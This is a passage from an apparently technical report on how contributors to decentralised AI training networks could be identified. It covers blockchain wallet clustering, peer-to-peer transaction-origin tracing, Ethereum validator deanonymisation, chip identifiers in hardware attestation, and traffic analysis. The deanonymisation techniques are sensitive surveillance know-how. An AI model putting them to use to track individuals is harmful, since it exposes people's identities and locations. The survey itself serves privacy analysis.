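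Still herself agreed that the shared-input rule was "highly reliable" and called only the behavioural rules error-prone. Moss gave her criticism little weight because her employer was developing similar rules. In an order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Attorney-Eyes-Only Disclosure of Heuristics Used by Government in Analyzing Blockchain Transactions*, he also barred Sterlingov from personally seeing how Reactor applies the behavioural rules. He reasoned that criminals who knew the details could change their behaviour to avoid detection. Outside researchers therefore can't check these rules either, though anyone with enough patience can check a shared-input link against the public ledger.

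According to the order, both sides seemed to agree that the detailed behavioural rules had no bearing on whether Sterlingov operated Bitcoin Fog. The rules helped establish which addresses belonged to the service and where its money came from. To connect Sterlingov to the service, prosecutors also used material found in his possession, forum posts, IP address analysis and traditional payment tracing. The jury convicted him in March 2024, and the court sentenced him to more than 12 years in prison. An appeals court has since upheld the conviction and found the forensic evidence sufficiently reliable, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction*.

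### Why Bittensor and Solana need other rules

Bittensor and Solana keep a running balance for each account, as a bank does. If Alice has 0.8 TAO in her account and pays 0.7, the remaining 0.1 stays there. Her payment draws on one balance and creates no change address, so neither of the Bitcoin rules applies. This makes it harder to link Alice's accounts to one another. However, an observer can learn more from each account, because her income and spending accumulate under one address instead of being spread over dozens.

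Several accounts can sign one Solana transaction, but the signers may be strangers, so an observer can't safely infer common ownership as under the shared-input rule. For example, an application can sign its users' transactions to pay their fees, and an observer who assumed that co-signers were always the same person would merge all those users into one.

Bittensor records which coldkey owns which hotkey, so that link needs no guesswork. Stake is weaker evidence of ownership, because many people can put their tokens behind a validator they don't own. The Cardano study describes a similar problem, in which one user's address refers to another user's staking key.

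An observer can try to link separate coldkeys by looking for a common source of money. If one account sends 2 TAO to each of five new coldkeys, and all five register miners within the hour, one operator probably controls them all. *LOCARD* (2026) used this kind of pattern to study money stolen from the exchange Bybit in 2025. It traced groups of addresses on the Ethereum blockchain back through up to three earlier generations, and described the result as only part of the laundering network. The method fails when the common source is an exchange, since thousands of unrelated customers withdraw from the same account.

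Two coldkeys that repeatedly send money to the same customer's deposit address at an exchange probably benefit the same person, though that person could be a landlord or business partner of both owners. If the exchange uses one deposit address for all its customers, sending money to that address doesn't link the coldkeys. Observers can also compare the times and amounts of transactions, but these may be similar only because the contributors run the same software.

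There seem to be no published error rates for any of these rules on Bittensor, and the Bitcoin figures can't be used in their place. Court rulings on account-based chains don't make up for the missing error rates. In SEC v. Balina (2023), which Schwinger also describes, a court accepted an expert's analysis of Ethereum transactions partly because nobody disputed which address was the defendant's, but that might be the main dispute in a training case.

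Proof of control is much better evidence than clustering. A contributor can prove control by signing a message with the wallet's key, and investigators may find the key on a seized computer. Even then, the key might belong to a friend or an employer who asked the contributor to look after it.

### Where the trail weakens

Unpaid volunteers may leave no financial record. Someone who lends a GPU to a network such as Petals doesn't need a wallet, so an observer has to rely on IP addresses, usernames and whatever the volunteer has made public. An assessment that covers only wallets would miss these people, so a low number of traceable wallets doesn't indicate how many volunteers took part.

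A network can also record contributions on a blockchain without paying for them there. RL Swarm registered peers on a test blockchain whose tokens had no market value, so participants had no rewards to cash out through an exchange. Their email logins were a more direct way to identify them. If a project later gives its early testers tokens with real value, the payout can link an old test account to a wallet that can be traced to an exchange. Projects that pay by bank transfer leave no public payment trail, but they hold contributors' names and bank details.

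In a pool, several contributors work under one hotkey and split the reward. The ledger shows the pool's income, so an observer may mistake a hundred small contributors for one large one. If the pool pays members on the chain, the payments publicly reveal their wallets and roughly how much work each did. If it pays them privately, only the pool's records show who they are.

Custodial accounts have a similar effect. A custodian, such as an exchange, holds coins for its customers and records their balances in a private database. If a contributor's rewards go straight to an account that the custodian uses for many customers, the public trail ends there. Transfers between customers don't appear on the chain. This protects the contributor from strangers, but it may help a state identify them, because one company has both the payment history and the customer's name.

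Privacy-preserving coins make payments even harder to trace. Monero conceals the sender, recipient and amount of each payment, and Zcash can do the same for users who choose it. If a contributor paid in TAO converts the money into such a coin, their history up to the conversion remains public. After that, an observer can try to match amounts and times, which at best gives a list of possibilities. The service that converted the money may have a customer record, so a legal request could still produce a name without anyone tracing the private coin. From July 2027, EU rules will prohibit exchanges from handling such coins for customers.

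## Matching wallets to IP addresses by watching messages

Even if a contributor's rewards never reach an exchange, an observer may be able to link their wallet to an IP address without any company's customer records. The ledger doesn't record the IP address of the computer that sent a transaction. But on many blockchains a transaction travels from peer to peer before it enters the ledger, and someone watching the network may be able to work out where it started.

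### How a message reveals where it began

When a Bitcoin user makes a payment, the user's computer sends the transaction to its neighbours, which pass it on until the whole network has it. The message contains a wallet address but not the sender's IP address, but each computer that receives it can record the IP address of the neighbour that delivered it.

Suppose an observer is connected to nearly every peer, and each hop takes 0.3 seconds. A transaction arrives from its source after 0.3 seconds and from the source's neighbours after 0.6 seconds, so the observer guesses that the first peer to deliver it is the source. If the observer isn't connected to the source, one of the neighbours delivers the transaction first and the guess is wrong.

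A message's route can also help identify who created it. Some networks limit which messages a peer relays, so a message that doesn't fit the usual relay pattern probably originated with the peer that sent it.

### Tracing Bitcoin transactions

Most Bitcoin users were hard to trace by first delivery alone. In 2014, about 90% of the roughly 100,000 peers were behind NAT or a firewall, where an observer couldn't connect to them. But each of these peers connected outwards to eight public peers, called entry nodes. *Deanonymisation of clients in Bitcoin P2P network* (Biryukov, Khovratovich and Pustogarov, 2014) showed that these eight connections can be used to distinguish one peer from another.

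A computer that joined the network announced its IP address to its entry nodes, which passed the announcement on. An observer with many connections to the public peers could use these announcements to identify some of the computer's entry nodes. Three entry nodes were normally enough to single out one computer, even among several behind the same NAT, because each computer chose its entry nodes from about 8,000 public peers. When a new transaction appeared, the researchers noted the first ten public peers to pass it on. If three of the ten were entry nodes of the same computer, they attributed the transaction to that computer.

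They tried this on Bitcoin's test network, which had about 240 public peers, using 424 transactions of their own. They traced 60% of the transactions to the right IP address with 50 connections to each public peer, and 41% with 20 connections. They chose not to trace real users on the main network, so they used a model to estimate the success rate there, which came to 11% at a cost of under €1,500 a month.

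An 11% success rate can still expose someone who sends many transactions. If each attempt were independent, an observer would have about a 90% chance (1 − 0.89^20) of tracing at least one of 20 transactions. The attempts aren't independent, though, because an observer who fails to learn a computer's entry nodes when it connects will probably miss all its transactions until it reconnects.

The method could also link two wallets that one person used in the same session, even if no payment connected them on the ledger. Wallet clustering would miss a link like that.

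### Random delays and Dandelion++

In 2015, Bitcoin's developers changed how transactions spread, adopting a method called diffusion. A peer now waits a separate random time before it announces a transaction to each neighbour. *Anonymity Properties of the Bitcoin P2P Network* (2017) found that anonymity under diffusion was roughly as poor as under the old method. The delays add noise to each arrival time, but the transaction still spreads evenly in all directions, so an observer with many connections can estimate where it started.

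*Dandelion* (2017) proposed separating a transaction's source from the centre of its spread. The transaction first travels along a single line of peers, called the stem, and only then spreads to everyone, in what the designers call the fluff phase. If each peer on the stem has a 10% chance of ending it, the stem is ten steps long on average. An observer who traces the spread back to its centre finds the last peer on the stem, not the first.

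The first version assumed that each peer sent only one transaction and that all peers followed the rules. Fanti, Bojja Venkatakrishnan and colleagues (2018) showed in *Dandelion++* that an observer could weaken the protection by watching several transactions from the same peer or by running peers that break the rules. Their revised design replaces the single loop of peers that carried all the stems with a more complex set of paths, so an observer must learn much more to trace a message. They meant it as a defence against mass tracing and wrote that it would not stop attacks on a chosen target. It also gives no guarantee against an internet provider that controls all of a peer's connections.

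How well Dandelion hides a transaction's source depends on how many peers the observer runs. *On the Anonymity of Peer-To-Peer Network Anonymity Schemes Used by Cryptocurrencies* (2022) tested Dandelion and Dandelion++ in simulations. According to a later review, *Techreport* (2026), an observer with 15% of the peers could narrow the source of a Dandelion transaction to the equivalent of about eight candidates. Large groups of peers with one owner may already exist. In the peer lists of the cryptocurrency Monero, *Friend or Foe?* (2025) found six blocks of IP addresses in which all 254 usable addresses appeared as peers. This looks suspicious but doesn't prove that anyone was using them to trace transactions. Monero uses Dandelion++ and can also send transactions over Tor. *Deanonymizing Monero Transactions in Tor Network* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that a node's own transactions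 take a distinctive route over Tor that can reveal their origin.

Bitcoin still relies on random delays. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Deanonymizing Bitcoin Transactions via Network Traffic Analysis with Semi-supervised Learning*, got around them by ignoring arrival times. They connected to a public node many times. For each transaction, they counted how many of these connections received an announcement and how many then requested the transaction. Both numbers tend to be higher for the node's own transactions, because no other node has announced them to its neighbours yet. Bitcoin now encrypts traffic between peers, but that doesn't help when the observer is one of the peers.

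The method's F1 score was between 0.50 and 0.74. This score combines the share of attributions that are right with the share of the node's own transactions that the method finds. A score of 0.50 could mean that half the attributions were wrong and the method missed half the node's transactions. Adding results from wallet clustering raised the scores by 20% to 40%.

### Ethereum validators' votes

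The strongest evidence from a live network concerns Ethereum. An Ethereum validator is an account whose owner has locked up 32 ether, the network's currency, for the right to vote on new blocks. Ethereum calls these votes attestations, which are unrelated to hardware attestation. *Deanonymizing Ethereum Validators* (Heimbach, Vonlanthen and colleagues, 2024) matched the votes to the IP addresses of the machines that sent them.

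Ethereum has more than a million validators, and each votes once every 6.4 minutes. To limit traffic, the network splits the votes into 64 channels. By default, a node passes on other validators' votes in only two of these channels, but its own validators vote in channels that change at random. About 97% of their votes (62 in 64) therefore go out through channels that the node doesn't normally serve. Someone running a neighbouring node who receives such a vote can infer that the validator probably runs on the node that sent it.

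A single vote is weak evidence, because nodes sometimes serve other channels for a short time. But a neighbour that stays connected for four hours could receive about 37 votes from each validator on the node, about 36 of them outside the node's usual channels. That many from the same validator would be hard to explain as accidents. Random delays don't hide the link, because the observer uses the vote's channel, not its timing. The observer also needs a connection only to that node, not to most of the network.

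Heimbach and colleagues ran four nodes for three days in May 2024, three in Amazon data centres on different continents and one on a server in Zurich, at about $100 a day each. They stayed connected to 4,372 peers long enough to analyse them, about half of those that accepted connections. They found validators on 52% of these peers and concluded that another 38% had none. They located 161,057 validators, more than 15% of those on the network.

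The first count of 252,895 included matches to 17 peers that seemed to host large, mixed sets of validators, as many as 84,165 on one machine. Heimbach and colleagues concluded these were probably services that help validators spread their messages quickly. Such a service receives votes early and passes them on, so its neighbours can mistake it for the source. Excluding the 17 peers removed 36% of the original matches. The researchers noticed the error because the validators clearly had different owners, so a small relay with one customer would be much harder to spot.

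They had no list of correct answers, so they checked the results indirectly. On 94% of the peers, the validators seemed to belong together, judging by who had funded them, where their rewards went, or whether their ID numbers were consecutive. About 27% of the peers passed this test automatically because they had only one located validator, and around 91% of the rest passed. This is good evidence that the validators on a peer had a common owner, but the validators could still have been running on another machine behind the peer. For 794 peers, more than one of the four nodes produced a result, and the results were identical in 96% of cases. That makes random errors unlikely, but a relay could cause the same error at all four nodes.

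The 15% is a share of validators, not people. One peer hosted 19,390 validators, probably for a company that manages other people's ether. Around 90% of the located validators were hosted with cloud companies, yet about half of the peers were on home connections. A single large operator can therefore account for much more of the 15% than hundreds of home users.

A node that serves all 64 channels defeats the method, because none of its votes look out of place. Fewer than 1% of peers did this, and it requires carrying far more traffic. Owders can also spread their votes over several nodes, or agree with trusted peers to pass on one another's votes so that an observer can identify the group but not the member. Dandelion is too slow for validators, who lose money when their messages arrive late. *Techreport* describes a trial in which ten validators on a test network sent their messages over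 Tor, which added an average delay of 0.6 seconds.

### Wallets that use someone else's server

Most people who use a blockchain don't run a node. Their wallet software sends transactions to a company's server, which passes them on to the network. An observer among the peers can then trace a transaction only as far as the company, though the company can still see the user's IP address.

The Ethereum wallet MetaMask, which has more than 30 million users, connects by default to the service Infura. Consensys (2022), which owns both, told users that Infura collects their IP address and wallet address when they send a transaction. It added that any such service receives these addresses because of how the web works. After complaints, Consensys said it didn't store the two together and was working to delete them after seven days. It also warned that running a node at home might make it easier to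 link an account to an IP address, because the home node broadcasts the transactions itself. Consensys' *Privacy Notice* (2024) allows disclosure to authorities when the law requires it.

A network observer may be able to link a wallet to an IP address without the company's help. *Deanonymizing Ethereum Users behind Third-Party RPC Services* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes an early version of the attack, which required the observer to send transactions and pay fees. The version in *Time Tells All* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) only requires watching encrypted traffic, as an internet provider can.

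After sending a transaction, a wallet keeps checking with the server whether the ledger has confirmed it. The researchers could recognise the server's positive reply from the size and order of the encrypted packets. On Ethereum, this reply comes within about three blocks (36 seconds) of the confirmation, so the user's wallet must be one of those that sent a transaction in that period. The researchers repeated this for the user's next transactions and kept only the wallets that appeared every time.

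Suppose there are a million other wallets and 500 of them, chosen at random, appear in each period. After one transaction, 500 wrong candidates remain. After two, the expected number is 1,000,000 × 0.0005² = 0.25. Matching takes a little longer on real ledgers because some wallets are very busy. A wrong wallet that appears in half of all periods has a one-in-eight chance of still being a candidate after three transactions.

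In tests on the researchers' own devices, three or four transactions were enough to identify the right wallet in 95% of cases on Ethereum's main network and 97% on Solana's test network. These figures apply to people who transact infrequently, who make up 99.97% of Ethereum's users. The attack starts from an IP address the observer is already watching. Someone who has only a wallet address and wants to find its owner would have to monitor a very large number of connections.

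### Applying this to training networks

These studies all measured cryptocurrency networks. What follows is reasoning from the designs of training networks, not a measurement of any of them.

On a Bittensor subnet whose peers publish their IP addresses, the chain already pairs each hotkey with an address, so the match doesn't have to be inferred.

Psyche is more like Bitcoin because its peers pass on one another's announcements at every step. Timing would matter if Psyche removed the IP addresses that the announcements may contain and nothing public linked Solana accounts to Iroh keys. The observer would then have to work out which connection was the source of a given account's announcements, much as Heimbach and colleagues did for validators.

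Frequent announcements would make this matching easier. Suppose an observer has eight neighbours, one of which is the source. The source delivers its announcements first 30% of the time, and each of the others does so 10% of the time. An observer who picks the first neighbour to deliver a single announcement will be right only 30% of the time. After 100 announcements, the source will have been first about 30 times and each of the others about 10 times, and the chance that another neighbour has caught up is well under 1%. A Bitcoin user might take years to send 100 transactions, whereas a training peer could make that many announcements in a day. But repetition doesn't correct a systematic error. If the source isn't among the eight, and one fast neighbour nearly always delivers its messages first, more data will make the observer more confident in the wrong answer.

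The method that uses Ethereum's channels wouldn't work if every training peer passed on every announcement, because no message would be unusual for the peer that sent it. It might work in a network that divides messages among groups of peers, for instance by slice of the model. Heimbach and colleagues warn other developers about this feature of GossipSub, the messaging protocol that Ethereum uses.

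Dandelion++ would probably protect a small swarm less well than a large one. To control 15% of the peers, an observer would need to add about 2,000 to Bitcoin's roughly 11,300 active nodes, but only about four to a swarm of 24. Stems also delay messages, but a few seconds matter less to a peer that trains for 20 minutes between exchanges than to an Ethereum validator.

Covenant-72B's peers didn't pass on one another's messages, so there was no route to trace. A network provider might still match a server's traffic to the public upload times in the storage buckets. All the peers upload in the same short window, so the regular rounds don't distinguish them, but missed rounds might. Suppose 24 peers each miss a random 10% of rounds. Any two of them have a 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% chance of both uploading or both missing in a given round, but only a 0.005% chance (0.82^50) of matching in all of 50 rounds,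 which take about 18 hours. The pattern from one server would then almost certainly fit only one hotkey. This assumes that the provider can recognise every upload and that peers miss rounds independently. Rounds that every peer missed because of a Cloudflare failure wouldn't help to tell them apart.

Payments create a separate risk of identification in any network that uses a blockchain. Suppose a Bittensor contributor trains on a rented GPU server and keeps the coldkey on a laptop at home. If the laptop uses a company's server to move the rewards, that company receives the home IP address together with the coldkey's transaction. The company could then link the contributor's hotkeys to a household that never exchanged data with the training network.

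## What attestation and work records reveal

A contributor can create a new wallet within minutes and can often change their IP address, but replacing the chip that does the training is expensive. Some networks have contributors prove what hardware they use, and this proof can contain a permanent identifier for the chip. The best-known joint training runs check the work instead of the hardware, so the risk of being identified by chip is still hypothetical for their contributors.

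Most of the evidence about chips comes from the manufacturers' own documentation. Nobody seems to have measured how often attestation has exposed a contributor to a training network.

### Why networks ask for proof

Contributors can cheat a network that pays strangers for computing power by claiming to have eight data-centre GPUs when they own one gaming card, registering the same machine ten times, or sending back made-up results. Checking the results catches much of this, but it can't keep anything secret, because a machine's owner can normally read whatever is in its memory, including private training data.

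Confidential computing keeps work secret by running it in a protected virtual machine, an isolated part of the computer whose memory the owner can't read. Hardware attestation lets an outsider check that this protection is in place. Runs that train open models on public text have less need for such secrecy, which may be one reason they haven't used confidential computing.

### How a hardware attestation works

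Suppose a contributor's server has an AMD processor and NVIDIA GPUs. The verifier, which may be a program or an online service, first sends the server a challenge containing a nonce, a random number used only once. The reply must include the nonce, so the contributor can't reuse an old reply.

Software in the protected virtual machine then requests a report from the processor. According to AMD's *SEV Secure Nested Paging Firmware ABI Specification* (2025), the software can add 64 bytes to the report, enough for a nonce and a hash of a training key. The processor's firmware adds its version numbers and a measurement, a hash of the virtual machine's initial contents. The firmware then signs the report with a private key that the software can't read. The GPU produces a similar report, with 64 measurement records.

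The verifier also needs to know that the signing key belongs to a genuine chip, so the report comes with a chain of certificates in which each authenticates the next. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) describes five certificates for an NVIDIA GPU. The first is NVIDIA's root certificate, followed by certificates for the GPU model, the authority that registers new GPUs, the individual GPU and the key that signs its reports. The verifier uses its own copy of the root certificate, in case somebody has tampered with the server's copy, and checks with NVIDIA whether any certificate has been revoked.

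Finally, the verifier compares the measurements with the manufacturer's reference values. An online service returns the result as a signed token, which the network can check without examining the full report.

### Where contributors have to attest

The clearest case is Targon, a Bittensor network that rents out other people's servers. In *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel® TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (Patidar, Bindra and colleagues, 2026), its developers explain that a server must pass an attestation before it can unlock its disk, and then another about every 72 minutes. Each attestation combines a report from the GPU with one from the processor.

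Targon records a server's IP address at the first successful attestation and rejects later attestations from any other address. A hardware provider whose address changes loses access to the virtual machine and has to request a new machine. Providers therefore have a good reason to get a fixed address, which is easier to trace than one that changes often. Targon can also connect the address to the chips and to the provider's identity on the network, although Targon's developers call the providers "anonymous and unverified".

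Targon's customers can use the servers for training, but the servers don't belong to one joint run. The table compares it with other networks.

| Network | What contributors' machines do | Hardware attestation |
|---|---|---|
| Covenant-72B | Joint training | None described |
| Psyche | Joint training | None described |
| Pluralis-8B | Joint training, mostly on consumer GPUs | Unavailable for most of its GPUs |
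| Targon | Any work that customers submit | Required about every 72 minutes |
| Chutes | Mainly run finished models | Used for confidential workloads |
| 0G | Training and other jobs | Part of the design |
| Super Protocol | Fine-tuning and other jobs | Part of the design |

Agar, who works at Chutes, describes building its attestation system for hardware that independent operators own. Chutes also has its own GPU test, which produces an encryption key tied to a GPU's physical properties.

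The two designs that include training are closer to the subject of this report. 0G describes a process in which machines bid for a training job, run it in protected hardware and produce an attestation for each step. NVIDIA describes how an existing model can be fine-tuned on protected machines from the Super Protocol marketplace. It is unclear how many independent contributors have trained models on either system.

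A claim that attestation exposed a contributor to Covenant-72B or Psyche would therefore need unusual evidence, for example that the contributor rented a machine whose host required attestation.

### Identifiers that single out a machine

Intel gives each processor or server a Platform Provisioning ID (PPID). Intel (2020) specifies that the PPID must appear in the certificate used to verify the machine's attestations, and that it doesn't depend on the version of the security software, so updates leave it unchanged. According to Intel's *API Specification for PCCS*, a machine can encrypt its PPID when it requests the certificate. This hides the PPID from anyone who intercepts the request, but not from a verifier, because the certificate contains the PPID in readable form.

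Servers with several processors also have a platform instance ID. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual, explains that a factory reset of Intel's security features creates a new platform instance ID. The reset may also change the PPID on these servers, because under Intel's definition the PPID can belong to the whole platform.

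AMD uses a signing key unique to each chip and firmware version. A firmware update changes the key, but AMD's *Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK) Certificate and KDS Interface Specification* (2025) shows that every certificate also includes a chip ID. Verifiers request the certificate from AMD's server by chip ID, so AMD can see which chip a verifier is checking and the IP address of the request. A verifier that stores certificates in advance reveals less about when it uses them.

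An AMD server's administrator can replace the chip ID in its reports with zeros, but this alone gives little protection, because the verifier still needs the chip's certificate to check the signature, and the certificate contains the ID. IETF's *CoRIM-SEV* (2024) describes an alternative signing key for cloud providers, derived from a secret that AMD shares with the provider. If the provider uses this key and masks the ID, a verifier can tell which company's cloud the machine is in, but not which chip it uses.

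NVIDIA burns a unique key into each GPU during manufacture and issues a certificate for it. NVIDIA says its online verification service collects users' IP addresses and each GPU's unique identity, and that it deletes this data when it no longer needs it. A contributor who runs the verifier locally still contacts NVIDIA to check whether it has revoked the GPU's certificate.

| Identifier | Who normally sees it | Same after a new run or wallet? | Same after a sale? | What changes or hides it |
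|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel PPID | Intel and the verifier | Yes | Yes | Perhaps a reset, on servers with several processors |
| Intel platform instance ID | Intel and the verifier | Yes | Yes, without a reset | A reset |
| AMD chip ID | AMD and the verifier | Yes | Yes | Masking, together with a cloud provider's key |
| AMD chip-specific key | AMD and the verifier | Yes | Yes | A firmware update, or a cloud provider's key |
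| AMD report ID | The verifier | Only in the same virtual machine | No | Starting a new virtual machine |
| NVIDIA GPU certificate | NVIDIA and the verifier | Yes | Yes | Replacing the GPU |

The network may receive less information than the verifier, depending on what the verifier passes on. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists a "Universal Entity Id" in its result tokens, and the standard for such tokens defines this as a permanent identifier for one device. To protect contributors, a network could keep only the pass or fail result.

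*Privacy-Preserving Decentralized AI with Confidential Computing* (Lee, António and Khan, 2024) proposed putting attestation reports on a blockchain so that anyone could check them, and warned that this might expose sensitive metadata. If a published report contains a chip ID, any reader can link two wallets that used the same server. Under the proposal, the network would also record the protected machine's public key after verification. Publishing only this key would reveal much less than publishing full reports.

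A server with eight GPUs is especially easy to recognise. Intel says one request to its verification service can cover up to eight GPUs. If the owner replaces a failed GPU, the other seven still match the old record.

A matching chip ID can also link unrelated contributors. Suppose a hosting company has 200 similar servers and assigns them to customers at random. Ten customers use theirs for one training run, and ten different customers use theirs for another run a month later. The chance that at least one server appears in both runs is about 41%. A repeated chip ID is good evidence that the same contributor returned if the contributor owns the machine, but weak evidence if the machine is rented.

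### From a chip to its owner

No public directory links chip IDs to their owners. The manufacturer may know which server maker or distributor received the chip, and the server maker may know who bought the finished machine. A warranty claim can connect a machine's serial number to a later customer.

These records may use different numbers for the same hardware. On AMD's newer server chips, for instance, the ID is a random number, whereas a warranty form is more likely to use the serial number on the server's label. An investigator then needs a company that recorded both, and seems more likely to find one for a large order of data-centre servers than for a single used GPU. There seem to be no published figures on how often such traces succeed.

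Even a perfect sales record identifies only the hosting company when a server is rented, and finding the customer requires that company's records. The sales record for a used machine may identify the previous owner, so the date of each sale is as important as the buyer's name.

### Chip registries and location checks

A government registry could replace this search with a single lookup. In April 2026, Ansari reviewed proposals to give advanced AI chips unique identifiers and record each chip from manufacture to destruction. He rated such a registry "near-term", meaning it needs engineering work but no fundamental research. Fewer than two dozen factories made the most advanced chips in 2023, so recording new chips as they are made would be fairly practical. Chips already in use would be harder to add.

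If owners must report every resale, a registry could connect a chip ID in an attestation to the chip's current owner, but not to a customer who rents the machine. A registry that lists only the first buyer has the same gaps as a sales record.

Ansari gives the same near-term rating to checking a chip's location with software. A server at a known place sends the chip a challenge and times the reply. Signals can't travel faster than light, so

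distance ≤ speed of light × round-trip time / 2.

If the reply takes 4 milliseconds, the chip is at most 300,000 × 0.004 / 2 = 600 km away. A circle of that radius is about twice the size of metropolitan France. Several servers in different places can narrow the area, but slow connections increase the distance limits. A study that Ansari cites estimated that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years.

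Checking a chip's location by how quickly it replies to a server is useful for export controls, which depend mostly on the country. It can also expose a false location that an IP address would support. A chip in Singapore can use a VPN to show a German address, but it can't reply to a server in Frankfurt within 4 milliseconds. However, the check is far too coarse to identify a building, and the person who controls the chip may live in another country.

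### Proving a chip is genuine without naming it

Networks can check that hardware is genuine without using a permanent identifier. Direct anonymous attestation, proposed in 2004, lets a chip prove that it belongs to a group of genuine chips without revealing which one it is. When the chip joins the group, the manufacturer gives it a credential for a secret number that only the chip knows. For each attestation, the chip uses a zero-knowledge proof to show that it has a valid credential without revealing the secret number.

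Complete anonymity would let one chip register as a thousand peers. The scheme therefore has an option that gives each chip a fixed pseudonym in each network. In simplified form, the pseudonym is

h^f mod p,

where h is a number computed from the network's name, p is a large prime number, and "mod p" means the remainder after dividing by p. Take p = 23 and a chip whose secret is f = 5. In a network with h = 2, the pseudonym is 2^5 mod 23 = 9. In a network with h = 3, it is 3^5 mod 23 = 13. Each network can recognise the chip when it returns, but with numbers of realistic size, nobody can tell that the two pseudonyms belong to the same chip.

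Intel used a related scheme, Enhanced Privacy ID (EPID), for the first generation of its protected hardware. EPID also allowed a misused key to be blocked without identifying its chip, because other chips could prove that they hadn't produced the suspicious signature. Both schemes hide only the chip's identity, so a peer's IP address, wallet and hours of activity remain as visible as before.

Anonymous attestation is now rare in data centres, partly because EPID relied on an online service that Intel ran. Companies wanted to verify their own machines without contacting Intel each time, which ordinary certificates allow. Intel closed the EPID service in April 2025 and now supports attestation with ordinary (ECDSA) signatures on all its products with TDX, the protection that Targon uses. The AMD and NVIDIA schemes described above aren't anonymous in this sense either, so a training network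 that wanted anonymous attestation would have little suitable hardware.

### How much an attestation proves

A valid attestation report is good evidence that a genuine chip ran particular software shortly after the challenge. It is weaker evidence that the chip did the training, unless the report also contains the peer's key or a hash of it. Without either, one machine could answer the challenge while another did the work.

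A report doesn't normally show who controls the machine either. According to the Ritual employee's essay, a report from an Intel-based virtual machine in Google's cloud looks just like one from a private basement running the same software. Amazon and Microsoft add their own signatures, which show that a machine is in their cloud. Intel has published a format that would let any hosting company sign a statement that it controls a certain server, but the tools weren't available when the essay appeared. If hosts adopt the format, an attestation could name the hosting company directly.

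Research in 2025 showed that someone with physical access to a server can undermine its attestations. This matters more in a peer-to-peer network than in a guarded data centre, because many contributors have physical access to their own machines. A chip ID is therefore more convincing if other evidence supports it, and less so if it appears in two distant places at once.

### Records of work

Networks that don't check the hardware still need to decide who has earned a reward, and the resulting records can be very detailed. At Covenant-72B's pace, a peer that never stopped could contribute to about 68 rounds a day.

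A validator's score is tied to the peer's key and doesn't depend on where the work took place. If a contributor switches from a server in Berlin to one in Singapore between rounds but keeps the same key, the scores look the same as if it had stayed in Berlin.

The signature on an update proves that someone with the private key approved the data, but the signer may have bought the result from somebody else.

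Psyche also has witnesses, peers that check which others have delivered their results. Nous Research explains that the network's Solana program chooses witnesses at random, and that they send it "witness proofs". Each proof contains a Bloom filter, a compact record of which items are in a set. The filter starts as a row of zeros. For each result that arrives, the witness uses several hash functions to pick positions in the row and sets them to one. An observer can test whether a result is in the set by computing its positions and checking that they all contain ones.

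Other results may have filled those positions by chance. With m positions, k hash functions and n results, the chance of a false match is about

(1 − e^(−kn/m))^k.

A filter with 1,024 positions, three hash functions and 100 results has a false-positive rate of 1.6%. (These are illustrative numbers, not Psyche's settings.) A single match is therefore weaker evidence than matches at hundreds of steps. A failed match proves that the witness didn't record that result, but not that the peer was idle, because the result may have been late or lost on the way.

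A witness proof is better evidence that a peer delivered something than that it trained honestly. Nous Research calls practical verification "still an open problem". Two GPUs can get slightly different results from the same data, so the network can't require an exact match. It instead gives some peers the same work and measures how similar their results are. One measure, the Jaccard index, divides the number of items two results share by the number of distinct items across both. If two peers each select 100 values and 80 are the same, the index is 80/120, or about 0.67. A strict threshold would reject honest peers, while a loose one would let some cheats through.

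Gaps in a peer's work record may reveal more about its operator than the work does. Psyche's peers report others that stop responding, and the program on Solana removes a peer after enough reports. If a peer repeatedly drops out during power cuts in one town, that would help locate it. Restarts that nearly always happen between 08:00 and 23:00 in one time zone could suggest where the operator lives. But a hosting company's maintenance or an automatic restart schedule could produce the same pattern, and many operators share a time zone.

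## Recognising training in encrypted traffic

An internet provider can't read a customer's encrypted traffic, but its volume, timing and destination might be enough to distinguish a training peer from a household backing up its photos.

Providers mostly keep flow records, not copies of the traffic. A flow record summarises one connection: the two IP addresses and ports, the start and end times, and the number of packets and bytes. Nobody seems to have published flow records from a joint training run. The training traffic figures below are calculations from the runs' technical papers, and the classification studies used small laboratory set-ups.

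### What one Covenant-72B peer sends and receives

Covenant-72B's peers send only a small part of each pseudo-gradient. Lidin and colleagues explain that the software divides it into blocks of 4,096 values and keeps the 64 largest in each block. Each of these takes 14 bits, 12 for its position in the block and 2 for a rounded value. The peer adds whatever it left out to the next round's pseudo-gradient. An update therefore needs

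64 × 14 / 4,096 ≈ 0.22 bits per parameter,

and for 72 billion parameters that is about 16 billion bits, or 2 GB. At 32 bits per value, the full pseudo-gradient would be 288 GB, about 146 times as large, which matches the compression ratio in the paper.

Each peer then downloads the updates that the validator selected, at most 20 per round, or about 40 GB. A round lasts 1,270 seconds, including the 70-second exchange. The averages over a round are

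16 billion bits / 1,270 s ≈ 12.5 megabits per second (Mb/s) up, and
320 billion bits / 1,270 s ≈ 250 Mb/s down.

The validator selected 16.9 updates on average, not 20, so the typical download rate was closer to 210 Mb/s. The training text adds little traffic, because a peer processes about 12 million tokens per round, which is less than 50 MB at four bytes per token.

This traffic is unusual in two ways. The exchanges happen at regular intervals because the training period has a fixed length, and every upload is almost exactly the same size because the software always keeps 64 values per block. The size also helps identify the run, since an 8-billion-parameter model compressed in the same way would produce uploads of only 0.2 GB.

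The published speeds are too low to move these volumes in 70 seconds. Lidin and colleagues report that time for nodes with at most 110 Mb/s up and 500 Mb/s down, but at those speeds the upload alone would take almost two and a half minutes and the downloads more than ten. Encoding the positions more compactly wouldn't explain the difference, because the downloads would still take seven minutes at the theoretical minimum of 7.36 bits per position instead of 12.

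The limits might apply to each GPU instead of each peer, which would multiply both by eight and cut the exchange to roughly 80 to 100 seconds. But *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues, 2026), which introduces the compression method, describes a single "test node" that stayed below these speeds, apparently meaning a whole peer. The paper's test with an 8-billion-parameter model has a similar gap. It took 12 seconds, although downloading 15 updates at 500 Mb/s would take more than 50 if the compression was the same. Someone may also have written megabits for megabytes, but neither paper settles the matter.

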